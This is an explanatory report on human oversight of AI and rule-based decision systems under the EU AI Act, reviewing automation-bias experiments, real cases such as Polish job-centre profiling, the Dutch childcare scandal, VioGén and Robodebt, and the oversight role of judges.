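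Caseworkers who answered alone got 49 per cent of the questions right, while those who received chatbot suggestions averaged 70 per cent. Even suggestions from the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, raised the score by 8 percentage points. The results were different on the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers received a wrong suggestion.

| Difficulty | Right without a suggestion | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion |
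|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11 questions) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20 questions) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which three quarters of the caseworkers could answer without help. How accurate the caseworkers thought their chatbot was had almost no relationship to its real accuracy (the correlation was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect). They agreed with bad chatbots about as often as with good ones. They also did not always use correct advice, and those with a perfect chatbot still got only 65 per cent of the hard questions right.

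Based on a rough calculation from the table, such a chatbot would raise accuracy on the hard questions if it were right more than about one time in six. On the easy questions, it would have to be right about four times in five to avoid lowering accuracy. This assumes that people react to suggestions in the same way however good the chatbot is, which fits what Gosciak and colleagues observed, but there were only four easy questions.

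The result matters for officials because they are better trained than these caseworkers, who cover a dozen or more programmes. An official who handles only housing benefit would find more of the questions easy. The same chatbot could therefore help a volunteer adviser but make a specialist's answers worse. However, Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to use Google or any other tool, whereas a specialist at work can look up the rule.

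Doctors also got better results with AI but missed some of its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 71 to 83 per cent with a language model's help. They switched to the right answer in 64 per cent of the cases where the model was right and they had been wrong. But when the model was wrong, it led them to give up a correct answer of their own 35 per cent of the time.

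### Does the person improve on the system alone?

An overseer improves accuracy only if the person and the system together do better than the system alone. Trials often fail to show this. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports on a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4, now an old model, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that they did better than the AI alone.

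In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. A panel of five experts had rated each drug as a poor, fair or best choice, worth 0, 0.5 or 1 point. The clinicians averaged 0.357 points on their own and 0.356 with recommendations from a simulated system, so the recommendations didn't help them overall. The system's recommendations were right two times out of three and would have scored 0.667 if followed every time.

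Human involvement clearly helped in some cases. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a comparison of ways to find job candidates. Human recruiters produced lists with a fairer gender balance than the AI alone, and more deliberation led to fairer lists. The fairest lists came from recruiters who first reviewed the AI's recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves.

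Unlike people who only approve or reject a finished result, the recruiters could add people the AI had missed. A benefits office could copy this by giving handlers time to review some files of their own choosing as well as the flagged ones. But a fairer gender balance does not show that the recruiters noticed particular mistakes or found better candidates.

### Does expertise in the subject help?

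Experience in the field helps people resist wrong advice, but even experienced people sometimes follow it. The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 radiology study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one a standard category for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

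| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the images wrong. A hospital that looked only at cases with correct suggestions would miss how much experience matters.

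The study compared readings made with correct and incorrect suggestions, but nobody read the images without a suggestion. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers therefore combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of incorrect ones, and we don't know how well these readers would have done alone.

A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, avoids this problem because the same nine readers assessed each case with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked a harmless spot as a suspected aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without these false alarms, but only 7 with them. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

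The very experienced group had only a few people, so the fact that it stayed at 19 does not prove immunity. Still, both studies suggest that expertise matters most when the advice is wrong. Radiologists can also compare a suggestion with an image that contains most of the evidence, while a handler who sees a fraud score may have no comparable evidence in the file, particularly before anyone has spoken to the claimant.

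Long service in a job does not guarantee expertise on a particular question. Among the Los Angeles caseworkers, who had four years of experience on average, those with more experience did only slightly better. They had to know many programmes, and only 4 per cent said they were very familiar with the material in the questions. A municipality choosing someone to oversee housing-benefit scores would do better to pick a person who knows housing benefit thoroughly than simply the one with the longest service.

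### Does knowledge of AI help?

In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. On this measure alone, technical knowledge seems to protect very well against automation bias. But the experiment also gives some reason to doubt that people who understand machine learning know when to distrust it.

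Clinicians who knew more about machine learning were slightly less accurate and slightly more confident. They also rated the recommendations as more useful, even though they rarely followed them. Since two thirds of the recommendations were right, people who ignored nearly all of them were rejecting good advice along with bad rather than detecting errors.

Jacobs and colleagues did not test participants' technical knowledge. A fifth of the participants, who were recruited through social media, described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning, a surprisingly high share for a group made up mainly of psychiatrists. Some may have overrated themselves, and overconfident people may also choose worse drugs. The experiment therefore does not show that a course in machine learning makes doctors worse at finding errors, nor does it support the idea that technical education makes them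 better at it.

In the policing study of 180 lay people, those who rated their AI literacy higher were not measurably better at trusting the AI only when it was right. The recruitment and banking professionals followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice, even though they were used to working with data and statistics and more than half often used decision-support systems.

Training people to question AI systems has had better results so far, though with students rather than professionals. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested a workshop on using a language model for a science task. Trained students were less likely to accept a suggested question to the model without changing it. When they accepted a vague one, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for untrained students. They also judged more accurately whether the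 model's answers were correct, and their advantage was larger when the question had been precise.

The workshop changed habits that also matter for officials, such as asking again instead of accepting the first answer. But the students were applying a recent lesson to a single task, with no queue of claimants. It is unclear whether the effect would last while a handler works through hundreds of files. Handlers also cannot ask a fraud score follow-up questions, so they would need to learn other checks, such as comparing the input data with the claimant's documents.

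The content of training probably matters more than its length. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an overview of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Those with a more favourable attitude to AI were less likely to correct wrong suggestions. A course that mainly makes staff enthusiastic about a new tool might therefore weaken their oversight of it.

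### Do explanations help?

Explanations often make people trust a system more, or find it more useful, without helping them tell good advice from bad. The policing study presented the AI's advice with no explanation, a text explanation, a picture explanation, or both. The texts stated the main factors behind a choice, the system's confidence and a similar earlier case. None of the explanations led people to follow correct advice and reject wrong advice more reliably. The retired officers who received both kinds of explanation reported higher trust than the others, but their decisions were no better.

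In the antidepressant study, the clinicians' average score fell from 0.357 to 0.262 when a wrong recommendation came with a common kind of explanation, a list of the four features of the patient's history that had contributed to it. With a wrong recommendation and no explanation, the score was 0.298. The drop from 0.357 to 0.262 was statistically significant, so the list failed to protect the clinicians, but the study did not establish that it did more harm than giving no explanation. *AI Consilium* mentions a similar result by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

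A language model's explanation may be a fluent paragraph or a reference to a source. In the experiment with 46 physicians, a supporting citation made participants much more willing to accept advice of either kind.

| The model's answer | Doctors switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one | Doctors kept their own right answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without a supporting citation | 34% | 92% |
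| With a supporting citation | 77% | 35% |

Doctors with cited answers corrected more of their own mistakes but resisted far fewer of the model's. The researchers sorted the answers by whether a citation supported them, so the answers may also have differed in other ways, such as how convincing they sounded. Even so, the figures are a warning for offices that plan to make a chatbot safe by having it cite the regulations. A citation helps officials catch errors only if they open the regulation and check that it supports the chatbot's answer. Gosciak and colleagues recommend exploring word-for-word citations for this purpose, but acknowledge that caseworkers may lack the time and motivation to check them.

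Other studies have found that explanations and interface design can help. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a study by Yang and colleagues in which visual explanations led people to use a system's recommendations more appropriately. They also cite work by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that make people think before they can accept advice. These features brought people's trust more in line with the system's reliability. One version asks for the person's own answer first. In the policing experiment, however, everyone gave an answer first, and explanations still made no difference.

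An explanation probably helps when it gives people something they can check against what they know. For a housing-benefit score, a handler can check "three changes of address" but not "risk factors: high". The experiments give no reason to assume that an explanation panel alone will make a handler better at finding errors.

### Do warnings help?

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The easiest way for a provider to make them aware is a warning, but experiments with warnings have had discouraging results. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people followed the generic model no less than the fair one,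 despite a warning that the generic model could lead to discrimination.

Warnings can also reduce trust in correct advice. Gosciak and colleagues advise caution with them for this reason, as the caseworkers in their study already rejected much good advice. A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help a handler decide which file to recheck, while a specific one, such as "this score is unreliable for self-employed claimants", at least directs attention to particular files. It is a reasonable guess that specific warnings would work better, but these experiments did not establish it.

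Making corrections easier may help more than warning people. In the experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. This supports the earlier advice against requiring written reasons for overriding the AI but not for accepting its suggestions.

### Why laboratory figures may mislead

The mammography results do not justify predicting that an inexperienced official will miss four out of five errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, points out that the radiologists were reacting to a simulated system and that the study's figures do not transfer directly to practice. The researchers had also built up the radiologists' trust with ten correct suggestions in a row before the errors began.

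Overall accuracy depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. In the main set of mammograms, 30 per cent of its suggestions were wrong. At that rate, the very experienced radiologists would get about 71 per cent of all images right. If only 5 per cent of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists reacted to right and wrong suggestions as before, they would get about 80 per cent right without being any better at catching errors.

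They might not react in the same way, though, when errors are much rarer or much more common than in an experiment where a third of the advice is wrong. People who meet an error once in several hundred cases may stop looking for one. With fraud scores, errors can be frequent. In the welfare office described earlier, three out of four high scores belong to honest claimants, so a handler who distrusted every flag would usually be right but would miss all the flagged fraud.

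The stakes are also lower in experiments. Participants risk a few euros at most, and their answers do not affect real claimants. Officials may take more care when the consequences are real, and they can phone the claimant or ask a colleague, whereas the Los Angeles caseworkers spent a median of about 37 seconds on a question. This suggests that experiments may overstate how often people miss errors.

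Other differences suggest the opposite. An official who clears a claimant later found to have committed fraud may have to explain that decision to a supervisor, while needlessly investigating an honest person may go unnoticed. Participants in an experiment do not face this imbalance, and they do not usually work through the same kind of file for months with a growing backlog.

Inattention is less of a flaw in such experiments than it might seem. In the caseworker study, 37 per cent of participants failed a difficult attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because caseworkers are often distracted at work too. Excluding them did not change the direction of the results.

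A short experiment also cannot show whether people keep using a tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a companion report on the caseworker chatbot, reports that use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot. Officials who stop using the chatbot avoid being misled by it but also lose its benefits.

Researchers can count the AI errors that participants miss because they inserted the errors themselves. In real casework, when a handler wrongly follows a fraud score, the file looks like any other completed one until the claimant objects or someone rechecks it.

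## What happened when officials were meant to check algorithms?

Authorities can seldom count the errors their staff miss in real casework, but some record how often staff change a system's output. Counsellors in Polish job centres changed 0.58 per cent of an algorithm's classifications, and Spanish police officers change about 5 per cent of the risk scores they see. These rates alone don't show whether anyone was careless, which also depends on how often the system was wrong and what the official could see and do.

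The known cases are also a biased sample, because journalists and auditors investigate systems that have harmed people, and hardly anyone writes about an office where a caseworker corrects a score. Several of the systems used fixed rules and no machine learning, although people tend to describe all the cases as failures of AI.

### Poland: five minutes per person

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used a profiling system to divide unemployed people into three profiles. The system followed fixed rules, giving points for answers to 24 questions and combining them in a formula. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that job centres had nothing to offer most people in profile III, about a third of the unemployed.

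Eight of the answers came from the job centre's records, such as the person's age, sex and education. A counsellor asked the other sixteen questions and ticked the closest answers on a list. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list so that nobody could game the test. The software displayed a profile, but the ministry kept the formula secret until a court ruled against it in 2016. The ministry had set the points so that about 60 per cent of people would land in profile II and 20 per cent in each of the others, without estimating anyone's chances of finding a job. A counsellor who doubted a result was therefore questioning a profile that had more to do with dividing a budget than with the person being assessed.

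Counsellors could change the profile, but they had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. They also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question.

At a rate of 0.58 per cent, a counsellor responsible for 234 people would change one or two profiles. Later figures were higher but stayed below 4 per cent. Yet 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how to do it and had at some point disagreed with the system. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* attributes the low rate mostly to lack of time, but also to fear of how supervisors would react if someone later questioned the decision.

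The official override rate understates how much counsellors influenced the results. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that staff who were critical of the algorithm often worked around it instead of openly correcting it. For example, homelessness was not one of the 22 possible answers on the list of obstacles to finding work, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" when she suspected that employers were turning someone away for having no address. Counsellors also described making sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score, which cut that person off from most help. None of this counted as an override, and unemployed people could neither see the ticked answers nor appeal against their profile.

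Other institutions eventually found what was wrong with the system. Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded that the profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have decided which data the system used, and the government then abolished it.

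### The Netherlands: a score without reasons

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities adopted a "risk classification model" that scored applications for childcare benefits by how likely they were to be inaccurate. The model used machine learning and could adjust itself without a programmer's intervention. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and applicants without it got higher scores.

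Civil servants reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand. They knew that a family's score was high but could not see the information behind it. A reviewer who cannot see that nationality raised a score cannot correct for that, and may search the file until something seems to explain the score.

The reviewers had considerable power, mostly to make a family's situation worse. They could label a parent a fraudster however small the mistake, and a missing signature was enough for the authorities to reclaim all the benefits a family had received. Payments stopped as soon as the model selected a family, so even a reviewer who cleared every honest parent would have acted too late to prevent the interruption. An override rate would therefore be a poor measure of oversight in this system.

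The tax authorities also had to show that their new methods recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the costs. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were true. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

Tens of thousands of families suffered, some lost their homes, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only one cause. Under a separate fixed rule, for example, parents labelled as fraudsters who owed more than €3,000 were automatically also labelled as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from repaying in instalments. Better oversight of the score would not have changed that rule or the harsh law on repayments.

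### Spain: a useful score that officers rarely change

Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to assess the risk that a woman's current or former partner will abuse her again. An officer answers a standard set of questions, such as whether the man used a weapon, and the software calculates a risk level using weights that its developers fixed in advance. VioGén is therefore a statistical questionnaire, not a self-learning model. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, which describes a similar regional tool, points out that the same is true of many tools for predicting violence.

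The officer sees the risk level and, unlike the Dutch reviewers, knows the answers that led to it. A higher level brings the woman more protection, such as regular patrols past her home. Officers may overrule the level if the evidence warrants it, and their training covers this, but they accept it about 95 per cent of the time. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by Eticas, concludes that this leaves the decision to an algorithm. Eticas, which audits algorithms, had to reconstruct the system from outside because the ministry never took up its offer of a free internal audit.

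The worst errors are fatal. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that since 2007, partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women who had been assessed with VioGén. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had been rated as negligible or low risk. Among all women rated as low risk, about 14 per cent have reported further harm.

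The score can still be useful despite these figures. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), about 85 per cent of women with active cases in November 2024 had a rating that implied little risk. If that share was similar in earlier years, these women accounted for 56 per cent of the killings in the review, and the other 15 per cent of women for 44 per cent. By this rough calculation, women with higher ratings were more than four times as likely to be killed as women with lower ones, even though they received more protection. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* compares the system's accuracy to that of a good cancer-screening test and quotes a criminologist who considers it "among the best things available".

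So an officer who usually accepts the score may be acting sensibly, but still needs to recognise the exceptions among tens of thousands of women with low ratings. That takes knowledge of how abusive relationships escalate, and AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) found that officers seldom had training in gender-based violence and that some relied on the software blindly. The women could sometimes point out a mistake, but Eticas found that only 35 per cent knew their score. Judging whether officers should overrule the score more often would require following up the cases in which they did. Spain overhauled the system in January 2025.

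### Avola: the right rules applied to the wrong data

Avola helps Dutch caseworkers decide whether someone is entitled to social assistance. It applies rules taken from benefits law and uses no machine learning. Rotterdam has used it since June 2022. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Rights of Rotterdam residents*, the caseworker gets a report with the advice, an explanation of how the rules applied and a list of the decisive data, and may depart from the advice. The city also states there that the advice can be wrong only if the information is incorrect.

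*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines how a caseworker in an unnamed Dutch city might miss that kind of error. It uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. The analyst first names a loss to prevent, such as the wrongful refusal of a benefit, and then maps who controls whom and who reports to whom, from the software up to the city council. Next, the analyst looks for actions or omissions that could lead to the loss and combines them into scenarios.

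In one scenario, the official data on a citizen are out of date. For example, a woman's partner moved out in March but is still registered at her address. The program Avola applies the household income rule correctly but still counts the partner as part of her household, so it advises refusal. The caseworker trusts the advice because the program "implements the law" and therefore seems immune to the biases of machine learning. If the woman complains, her complaint goes back to the same caseworker. Unless someone compares complaints across files, the developer never learns that the error is recurring.

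This scenario is hypothetical, and none of the study's eight participants was a caseworker. The city did not track Avola's errors, so it is hard to say how often anything like this happens. Its impact assessment describes the errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. The study also doesn't establish how much time caseworkers have, although one participant from a civil-society organisation suspected that time pressure and the need to justify deviations discourage them from disagreeing.

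### Robodebt and HART

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, also used a fixed rule. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earned 13,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the second half. The scheme would assume an income of 500 dollars in every fortnight and demand repayment of benefits the person was entitled to.

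In most cases no official checked the result, so there was no override rate to measure. Staff had previously looked into such discrepancies, for example by contacting employers, but the scheme largely dropped this step and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. It raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about the method before the scheme began.

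HART, which Durham Constabulary in England introduced in 2017, used machine learning to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers saw the category and made the final decision on whether to charge a suspect or offer a place on a rehabilitation programme. The EDPS reports that officers frequently followed the algorithm and treats this as a classic case of automation bias. That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence, because "frequently" is not a measured rate and officers may have had good reasons to agree with many of the categories.

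The AI Act generally excludes purely rule-based programs, so Article 14 would probably not apply to Avola, or to new versions of Robodebt or the Polish profiling. People without technical training could have followed these systems' rules if anyone had shown them the rules, so the kind of opacity found in machine learning cannot explain those failures.

### Where a check did find errors

The clearest example of officials catching errors in real use is the passenger-data system described earlier, where officers rejected most of the software's matches. They had some advantages over a VioGén officer. They could expect most matches to be wrong, and they could often settle a doubtful one by comparing the passenger's details with a police record. A VioGén officer has no record that can show whether a man will attack his former partner. Still, the number of matches rejected doesn't show how many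 of the confirmed matches were wrong.

Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a machine-learning model that selected benefit applications for closer examination. One aim was to keep people out of debt by catching overpayments before they were made. The model passed its tests after some adjustments, but the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that in live use it wrongly flagged certain groups disproportionately often, and the city ended the project. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* gives September 2023 as the end date.

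Finding this required comparing flags across groups, which some other authorities never did. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

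### Which failures would technical training have prevented?

*How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish profiling, criticises earlier research for focusing on the mental limitations of individual staff. It finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shape what frontline staff can oversee. Identifying what the officials in each case lacked helps to judge what training could change.

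| Cause | Examples | Would technical training have cured it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Spanish officers with little training in gender-based violence; the trusting caseworker in the Avola scenario | In the Avola scenario, probably; in Spain, mostly not |
| Missing information | Dutch reviewers without reasons for a score; the secret formula in Poland | No |
| Missing time | Five-minute interviews in Poland | No |
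| Missing authority | Polish counsellors who feared their supervisors; no reviewing official in most Robodebt cases | No |
| Wrong incentives | Dutch recovery targets; performance bonuses in Poland | No |

A data scientist doing the Dutch reviewer's job would have seen the same unexplained score. Training might have prompted the reviewer to ask whether nationality was an input, but even politicians and supervisory bodies could not get meaningful information about the model. Polish counsellors had 20 seconds per question, and a statistics degree would not have given them more time.

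Authority requires more than the technical ability to change a result. The EDPS notes that operators may hold back because they fear the system will later turn out to have been right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Training can help with the second worry but not the first. Even experts can lack authority. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust school grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help, it was asked to sign non-disclosure agreements.

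Incentives can lead skilled officials to use their skill in ways that do more harm. Polish job centres with better results received extra money, which they could spend on staff bonuses. This gave counsellors a reason to offer scarce programme places to people who would probably have found work anyway. In Australia, the problem was known before the scheme began, and the government still went ahead.

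Technical training would have helped most where officials misunderstood what a system could get wrong. The caseworker in the Avola scenario needs to know that a program can apply the law correctly to false facts, and where those facts come from. This can be taught quickly and without any programming. HART's officers might have benefited from knowing how often its high-risk category was wrong. The Spanish officers mainly needed to know more about domestic violence. In Amsterdam, technical competence was essential for the people who evaluated the model, but not for every caseworker who used it.

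Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) implies that fixing all five causes would not be enough. It argues that nobody can reliably measure an individual's risk of committing fraud or a crime, so a reviewer has no sound basis for checking the score, and it calls for a ban on risk profiling in policing, migration and social security. The Dutch case supports this argument well because the score itself stopped the payments. The argument is less convincing where the score only prompts an investigation that can establish the facts, or where, as with VioGén, police must decide immediately whom to protect and would otherwise rely on their own prediction.

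## What does oversight ask of judges?

Two papers from 2026 conclude that courts should not leave the oversight of high-risk AI systems to individual judges, even though judges usually have safeguards that the Polish counsellors and the Dutch reviewers lacked. No supervisor may order a judge to follow a risk score, lawyers can challenge the score in a hearing, and the judge must give reasons for the outcome. These safeguards make a courtroom seem a likely place for someone without technical training to oversee a high-risk system, if that is possible anywhere.

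### Which court tools are high-risk

The justice entry in Annex III, point 8(a), covers AI that helps judges with their core work on facts and law, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. In the examples on the European Commission's service desk for the AI Act, how close a tool comes to the judge's own reasoning matters much more than how advanced it is.

| Task | High-risk | Not high-risk |
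|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Writing a judgment, or its reasoning, from the case file | Improving the style of a judgment the judge has written |
| Legal research | Choosing precedents by analysing the facts and suggesting how they apply | Searching a database by keyword or area of law |
| Evidence | Possibly: summarising transcripts or selecting the key arguments | Transcribing hearings; building a timeline of documented events |
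| New claims | Recommending whether a claim is admissible | Sorting claims by type, such as contract or inheritance |
| Assigning cases | Possibly: assessing whether the court has jurisdiction | Distributing cases by workload, specialisation and holidays |

A system that drafts small claims decisions from legal templates is high-risk even though the sums are small, and the Commission allows it no exemption because it works so close to the decision. Purely administrative tools, such as those that anonymise judgments or check that someone has paid the court fee, are not on the list of high-risk uses. These readings are not binding. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

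The timeline example is open to doubt. In a trial with 4,000 text messages, a program that picks the events for the timeline strongly influences what the judge reads first, even if it draws no conclusions. A transcript can also contain serious errors, such as "I did" in place of "I didn't", and the Commission accepts that such mistakes may affect fundamental rights. But people who were in the room can spot that error, while only someone who has read all 4,000 messages would notice that one is missing from the timeline.

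Under Recital 61, AI may support judges' decision-making power or their independence but should not replace it, and the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". *AI systems in judicial decision making* treats this preference for support over "robot judges" as the distinctive European approach. Because recitals are not operative provisions, the recital's wording does not by itself ban automated judgments. It also leaves open how much the judge must contribute, since even a judge who signs a machine-written draft after thirty seconds has formally taken the final decision.

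### Why the task may be too big for one judge

Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, starts from Article 26, which requires a court that deploys a high-risk decision-support system to find competent overseers. The judges who use the system are the obvious candidates, and Banks calls them "in-the-loop" because they review each output. Banks then assesses the professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases that judges bring to oversight, and finds the task too big for them alone.

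A judge's main responsibility is to decide the case at hand impartially, on its own facts and with reasons. This role is well suited to checking a single AI output but poorly suited to finding a pattern of errors across cases, because a judge who searched colleagues' files for one would be relying on material that the parties had never seen. Judges also know how to test a witness's story, but nothing in a normal legal career teaches them to ask how often an AI system's high score turns out to be wrong.

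A risk score can appeal to a judge for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac of a tool used in Virginia to predict whether sex offenders would reoffend. Sentences for rape became shorter after the tool was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac's explanation was that a low score worked as a second opinion, which made judges more comfortable with leniency, and that a judge could later point to the score if the person reoffended.

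Judges can also remain biased when they are given a score. Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, also cited by Valdivia and colleagues, found that judges treated defendants of different races differently even when the score was the same. This looks like the selective adherence described earlier, a theme of Banks's article. AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, a description of a doctoral project in Amsterdam and Tilburg, warns that if judges use their discretion in very different ways, the court treats litigants unequally and loses the consistency that was one reason to automate.

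Banks proposes another way of involving judges in oversight that would satisfy the Act and protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably. Judges can contribute without reviewing every output as it arrives. For example, a few could help decide which questions a tool may answer, or reread a sample of closed cases with a statistician. Judges are hard to replace in this work because only someone who knows how courts reason can tell a legally wrong suggestion from an unusual but defensible one.

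*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026), a Tilburg University paper in the journal *Media Laws*, examines whether judges have the capacities that the AI Act envisages. It argues that responsibility should not rest solely with judges, since they may lack full control over the systems. Instead, it proposes that dedicated oversight bodies take it on, combining human involvement in a system's design with human review of its results. The paper also discusses the criticism that human oversight can serve to legitimise indiscriminate use of AI in courts.

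The two proposals are compatible, but Banks focuses on the role judges should have, and the Tilburg paper on which body should carry the responsibility. A dedicated body does not relieve the judge of much, because the person who loses the case will appeal against the judgment, not the body's report. Contini, Ontanu and Velicogna (2024), in *AI Accountability in Judicial Proceedings*, point out that judges remain accountable for the outcome even when they do not control the system.

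### Is a model like an expert witness?

A reasonable argument against both papers is that judges have always had to decide about things they could not investigate themselves. A judge with no medical training hears two surgeons disagree about an operation, asks how each reached their view, and chooses between them. The judge can ask similar questions about a model: what its developers designed it to do, how often it is wrong, whether it suits this kind of case, and what information it had. None of these questions requires an understanding of code. On this view, Article 14 adds little to what the law of evidence already requires of judges.

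A risk score is most like expert testimony when it is presented as evidence in open court, where both sides can see it and someone can answer for it. Even then, courts have accepted a good deal of secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, although the company did not disclose how it weighed the factors. The court required a written warning about the score's limits, but few judges would accept an unexplained opinion from a surgeon, even with such a warning.

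Nobody can cross-examine a model. A lawyer can sometimes rerun it with one fact changed, which is close to asking an expert whether their view would be different if the patient had been diabetic. But a good expert can also reply that the question misses the point or that the file lacks something important, while a model with twenty inputs only returns a score from those inputs. The best substitute may be testimony from the officer who filled in the form, the developer who chose the threshold, or an independent statistician.

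The comparison fails more seriously for tools that judges use in their own office. A drafting assistant's output is not evidence. The parties do not see it and no opposing expert criticises it, so the judge cannot rely on their skill at weighing contested evidence. Such a tool may also suggest what the law means, and courts in most European countries do not hear experts on their own national law.

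The courts' record with human experts is not wholly reassuring either. Valdivia and colleagues recall that the American Psychiatric Association acknowledged in 1982 that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of dangerousness were unreliable. Experts had often made these predictions from little data, and they seemed so authoritative that a judge or jury could accept their conclusions without really considering the question. A judge who defers to a confident psychiatrist may well defer to a numerical score too.

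*The use of data from information systems in court proceedings* (2026) sets a much higher standard. It requires courts to be technically and methodologically able to examine whether an algorithm is reliable and validated, how it works and what data it was trained on. If every judge had to meet this standard personally, hardly any could use AI lawfully. The standard is more realistic for the court as a whole, which can appoint an expert, as the Austrian court did in the dispute over the 10-euro phone contract.

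### The Basque partner-violence score

Judges in the Basque Country receive a risk score without an expert to explain it. Since 2009, police there have used a questionnaire called EPV to assess the risk that a man will seriously injure or kill his partner. An officer answers 20 questions, for instance about weapons and jealousy, and adds up the points. The police send the result to the court with their report, and the judge decides whether to order the man to stay away. Some judges must decide within an hour. EPV assigns fixed points to each answer and may fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system, but a judge who sees only the result is in much the same position as one who sees only a machine-learning model's score.

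Valdivia and colleagues (a computer scientist, a legal scholar and a Basque judge) reanalysed the developers' published figures, which covered 1,081 men whose partners had reported them to the police. Police had classed 269 cases as severe violence and 812 as less severe. The developers recommended treating a score of 10 as high risk, but other thresholds were possible.

| Threshold | Severe cases rated high-risk | Less severe cases rated high-risk |
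|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65% | 35% |
| 10 | 48% | 19% |
| 12 | 29% | 6% |

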